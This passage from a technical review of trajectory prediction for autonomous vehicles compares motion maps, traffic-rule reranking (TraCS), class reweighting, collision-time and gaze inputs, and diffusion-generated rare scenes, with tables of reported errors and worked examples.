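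Motion maps had a clearer advantage over the two generative networks. When each method could make three forecasts, maps did better on the campus data whatever the size of the training set. They also beat the LSTM and the transformer on the laboratory data when only 10% of it was used for training, but the neural networks were better with 90%. Cars were rare in the campus data, and their results varied too much between runs to show which method handles a rare class best.

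A motion map also has to be built from recordings of the place where it is used. A robotaxi company that drives the same streets every day could build one for cyclists, but the map would not help a car on a street that nobody has recorded. The study measured only prediction errors.

### Using traffic rules to rank the forecasts

TraCS, the method in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, leaves the prediction model and its six paths unchanged and only adjusts their confidences. A large language model translates traffic rules into a logic program. A second language model checks the meaning and a compiler checks the syntax. The program then estimates how well each path complies with the rules. If the original confidence in path $k$ is $p_k$ and the rules give it a share $r_k$, the new confidence is

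$$p_k^{\text{new}}\propto p_k\,(6\,r_k)^w$$

where $w$ is 1 if TraCS trusts the rules in this scene and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.3 to a pedestrian walking along the road and 0.2 to the same person using a crosswalk. If the rules give these paths shares of 0.1 and 0.4, the products are 0.18 and 0.48, and the crosswalk path now ranks first. If none of the six paths includes the person's actual movement, reranking cannot help.

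The table shows how TraCS changed a score that combines the error of the top-ranked path with a penalty for low confidence. Lower scores are better.

| Class | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | −2.1% | −1.4% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | −0.4% | −0.1% | −0.6% |
| Motorcyclists | −0.8% | −0.6% | −0.8% |
| Buses | −1.6% | −0.6% | −1.7% |
| Vehicles | −0.1% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

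TraCS improved predictions most for pedestrians and buses and had only a tiny effect on those for cyclists. It helped mainly in the tenth of scenes where the original model did worst. The average improvement in those scenes was 9 to 19 times the overall average, so TraCS could matter more to a planner than the small changes in the table suggest.

The main difficulty is deciding when to apply the rules. Applying them in every scene made all three models worse. Choosing the scenes perfectly would have produced gains 9 to 21 times as large as those TraCS achieved. Uber's software in Tempe also relied on the assumption that pedestrians cross mainly at crosswalks, and a rule-based system could repeat that mistake with pedestrians who cross elsewhere if it applied its rules at the wrong moment.

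Evaluating the rules is also slow, at about two scenes per second, so the method would need to run faster before a car could use it with every new forecast. Nobody seems to have tested TraCS with a planner.

### Giving rare cases more weight

One way to give rare classes more influence is to weight each class's average loss $\bar L_c$ according to its share of the examples, $p_c$:

$$L=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,p_c\,\bar L_c}{\sum_c w_c\,p_c},\qquad w_c=p_c^{-\gamma}$$

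Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the plain average, and $\gamma=1$ gives every class equal weight. For a dataset with 90% vehicles, 8% pedestrians and 2% cyclists, the weights are:

| $\gamma$ | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With equal class weights, one cyclist counts as much as 45 vehicles, so a few unusual cyclists can have a large effect on training. If all examples are equally noisy, the training signal becomes about as noisy as it would be with a seventh of the data. Resampling, which shows the model the rare examples more often, has a similar average effect and the same drawback.

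Most tests of these "long-tail" methods define rare cases by how hard they are to predict, often using the error of a simple constant-velocity forecast. The methods may help with swerving cyclists, but the rare cases they target can also be mostly cars making U-turns. *CDKFormer* (2025), for example, describes a model for unusual trajectories that predicts only vehicles.

Makansi and colleagues compared resampling and reweighting with their own method, which adds a second loss that makes the network represent hard cases similarly so that it can learn what they have in common. The table gives the final error for all cases and then for the hardest 1%.

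| Training method | ETH-UCY pedestrians | nuScenes, from above | nuScenes, car's camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 0.32 / 0.87 m | 0.32 / 1.02 m | 7.1 / 36.2 pixels |
| Resampling | 0.53 / 1.22 m | 0.37 / 1.33 m | 10.2 / 21.6 pixels |
| Reweighting | 0.56 / 0.76 m | 0.58 / 1.67 m | 14.5 / 16.2 pixels |
| Added loss for hard cases | 0.32 / 0.71 m | 0.30 / 0.85 m | 7.0 / 27.5 pixels |

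Reweighting more than halved the error on the hardest cases in the camera data, but it doubled the average error. On nuScenes from above, it increased both errors. The added loss reduced the error on the hardest cases in all three tests without raising the average error. *AMD* (2025) also notes that improving forecasts for rare trajectories often makes forecasts for common ones worse.

These experiments did not weight the road-user classes, so they do not show how much giving cyclists more weight would reduce accuracy on vehicles. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* mentions an earlier model with a class-balanced loss that struggled to perform best in every class. A moderate value such as $\gamma=0.5$ might be a reasonable compromise, but it needs testing with separate results for each class.

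Avineri and colleagues weighted large errors instead. For an error $e$ in either coordinate, their loss is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le 1\text{ m}\\ 1.2\,e^2 & \text{if } |e|>1\text{ m}\end{cases}$$

This change is mild, since squaring already makes a 2 m error count 16 times as much as a 0.5 m error, and the extra factor raises that only to about 19. The change still accounts for the 35% fall in forecasts with an average error above 1 m. The average error also fell, so there was no obvious trade-off, but the test covered only pedestrians at one German intersection.

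### Approaching cars, crossings and gaze

A pedestrian's next move depends partly on the traffic, so Avineri and colleagues also gave their model the time to collision with up to nine vehicles. This is how long the pedestrian and a vehicle would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. They also marked one zebra crossing and three informal crossing areas by hand, and added an input for whether the pedestrian was in one of them.

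Adding these numbers directly to the pedestrian's positions raised the average error from 0.21 m to 1.56 m. This may be because the software entered a zero whenever fewer than nine vehicles were present, and a time to collision of zero would normally mean an immediate crash. The successful version compressed the collision times and crossing zones into two numbers each before using them.

| Inputs | Loss | Average error | Forecasts off by more than 1 m on average |
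| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | Standard | 0.210 m | 247 |
| Positions, collision times and zones | Standard | 0.205 m | 213 |
| Positions | Large errors weighted | 0.190 m | 161 |
| Positions, collision times and zones | Large errors weighted | 0.184 m | 107 |

The counts fell by 57% from the first row to the last, from 247 to 107, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 59,095 test forecasts overlap heavily. The team made a new forecast for each pedestrian every fifth of a second, and the forecasts came from at most about 420 people, or roughly 140 forecasts per person. The fall of 140 is about as large as the number of forecasts for one average pedestrian, so it could depend on a handful of people. Avineri and colleagues say their results are not evidence of a lower crash risk.

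A car could also use a pedestrian's gaze to predict their movement. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) asked 51 people to cross in front of automated shuttles in virtual reality. The researchers then forecast each person's movement over the next two seconds.

| Information added to movement and distance | Final error | Reduction |
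| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.9 cm | – |
| Head direction | 23.2 cm | 3.0% |
| Eye direction | 23.0 cm | 4.0% |
| Situation | 22.7 cm | 5.2% |
| Eye direction and situation | 21.9 cm | 8.5% |

Eye direction helped most when the shuttle approached at 45°, where people had to turn to see it. Labels for what someone was looking at, such as the shuttle or their destination, mostly did not help. The small advantage of eye direction over head direction was not conclusive after correction for multiple comparisons. Head direction may therefore be a practical substitute, because a car's cameras can estimate it much more easily.

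The "situation" included the angle of approach, the number of shuttles and whether the shuttle would yield. A self-driving car plans whether to yield, so it could pass that information to the prediction model without a new sensor. However, the reductions are at most 2 cm, and the participants had to walk to a fixed goal, while real pedestrians may look at their phones or change their destination. The study did not test whether better forecasts would have changed how the shuttles drove.

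### Can simulation replace missing examples?

Some researchers generate variations of rare examples instead of repeating them. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) first train a prediction model for two-thirds of the usual time. They then find scenes where it badly mispredicts at least one road user, and use a traffic simulator to create new versions of those scenes.

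The simulator adds noise to the recorded paths and then removes it step by step, which produces slightly different but plausible paths. The road user whom the prediction model mispredicted gets only a quarter of the full noise, so their movement stays close to the recording. Road users who interact with them get 60%, and everyone else gets the full amount. Penalties discourage the last group from colliding or leaving the road. The prediction model then trains on the new scenes, and the process repeats.

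In tests on Waymo's data and Argoverse 2, this improved forecasts for both hard and ordinary cases. Every method compared trained on the same number of examples per round, so the improvement did not come simply from more training.

For cyclists, the method's main limitation is that it needs a recorded example. The simulator can place different traffic around a cyclist swerving to avoid a car door, but only if the data includes such a swerve. The search for hard cases also measures errors in metres, so it probably selects fast vehicles more often than pedestrians. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each class, such as the worst 5% of forecasts for pedestrians, for cyclists and for vehicles. Park and colleagues evaluated only prediction.

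### Do any of these remedies improve driving?

The best evidence of better driving comes from larger models and datasets. When Baniodeh and colleagues scaled up Waymo's models, performance in closed-loop simulation improved as the training loss fell. They found that the best model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about four times as large and uses two to three times as much data.

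At the same computing power, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best motion prediction model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more examples to learn the less common situations, and that choosing training data better might help. That would fit a shortage of examples of unusual cyclist behaviour, but they do not split their driving results by road-user class.

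More data may eventually bring little benefit. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models that control the simulated car themselves. A model that imitated recorded driving collided and left the road less often when trained on more scenes, but the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. If 16% of those scenes included a cyclist, as in Waymo's dataset, about 3,200 would have had one. By then the model might handle ordinary traffic well but have learned little about cyclists. A model that learned by trial and error had far fewer collisions, so the training method can matter as much as the number of scenes.

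The class-specific Delft models would be good candidates for a driving test because they improved forecasts for every class. Researchers could run the original and modified versions of PGP with the same planner, in scenes where a cyclist or pedestrian might enter the car's path. If the modified version reduced collisions from 5% of scenes to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 independent scenes per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer scenes if they tested both versions on the same ones or measured how late the car brakes instead of counting only collisions.
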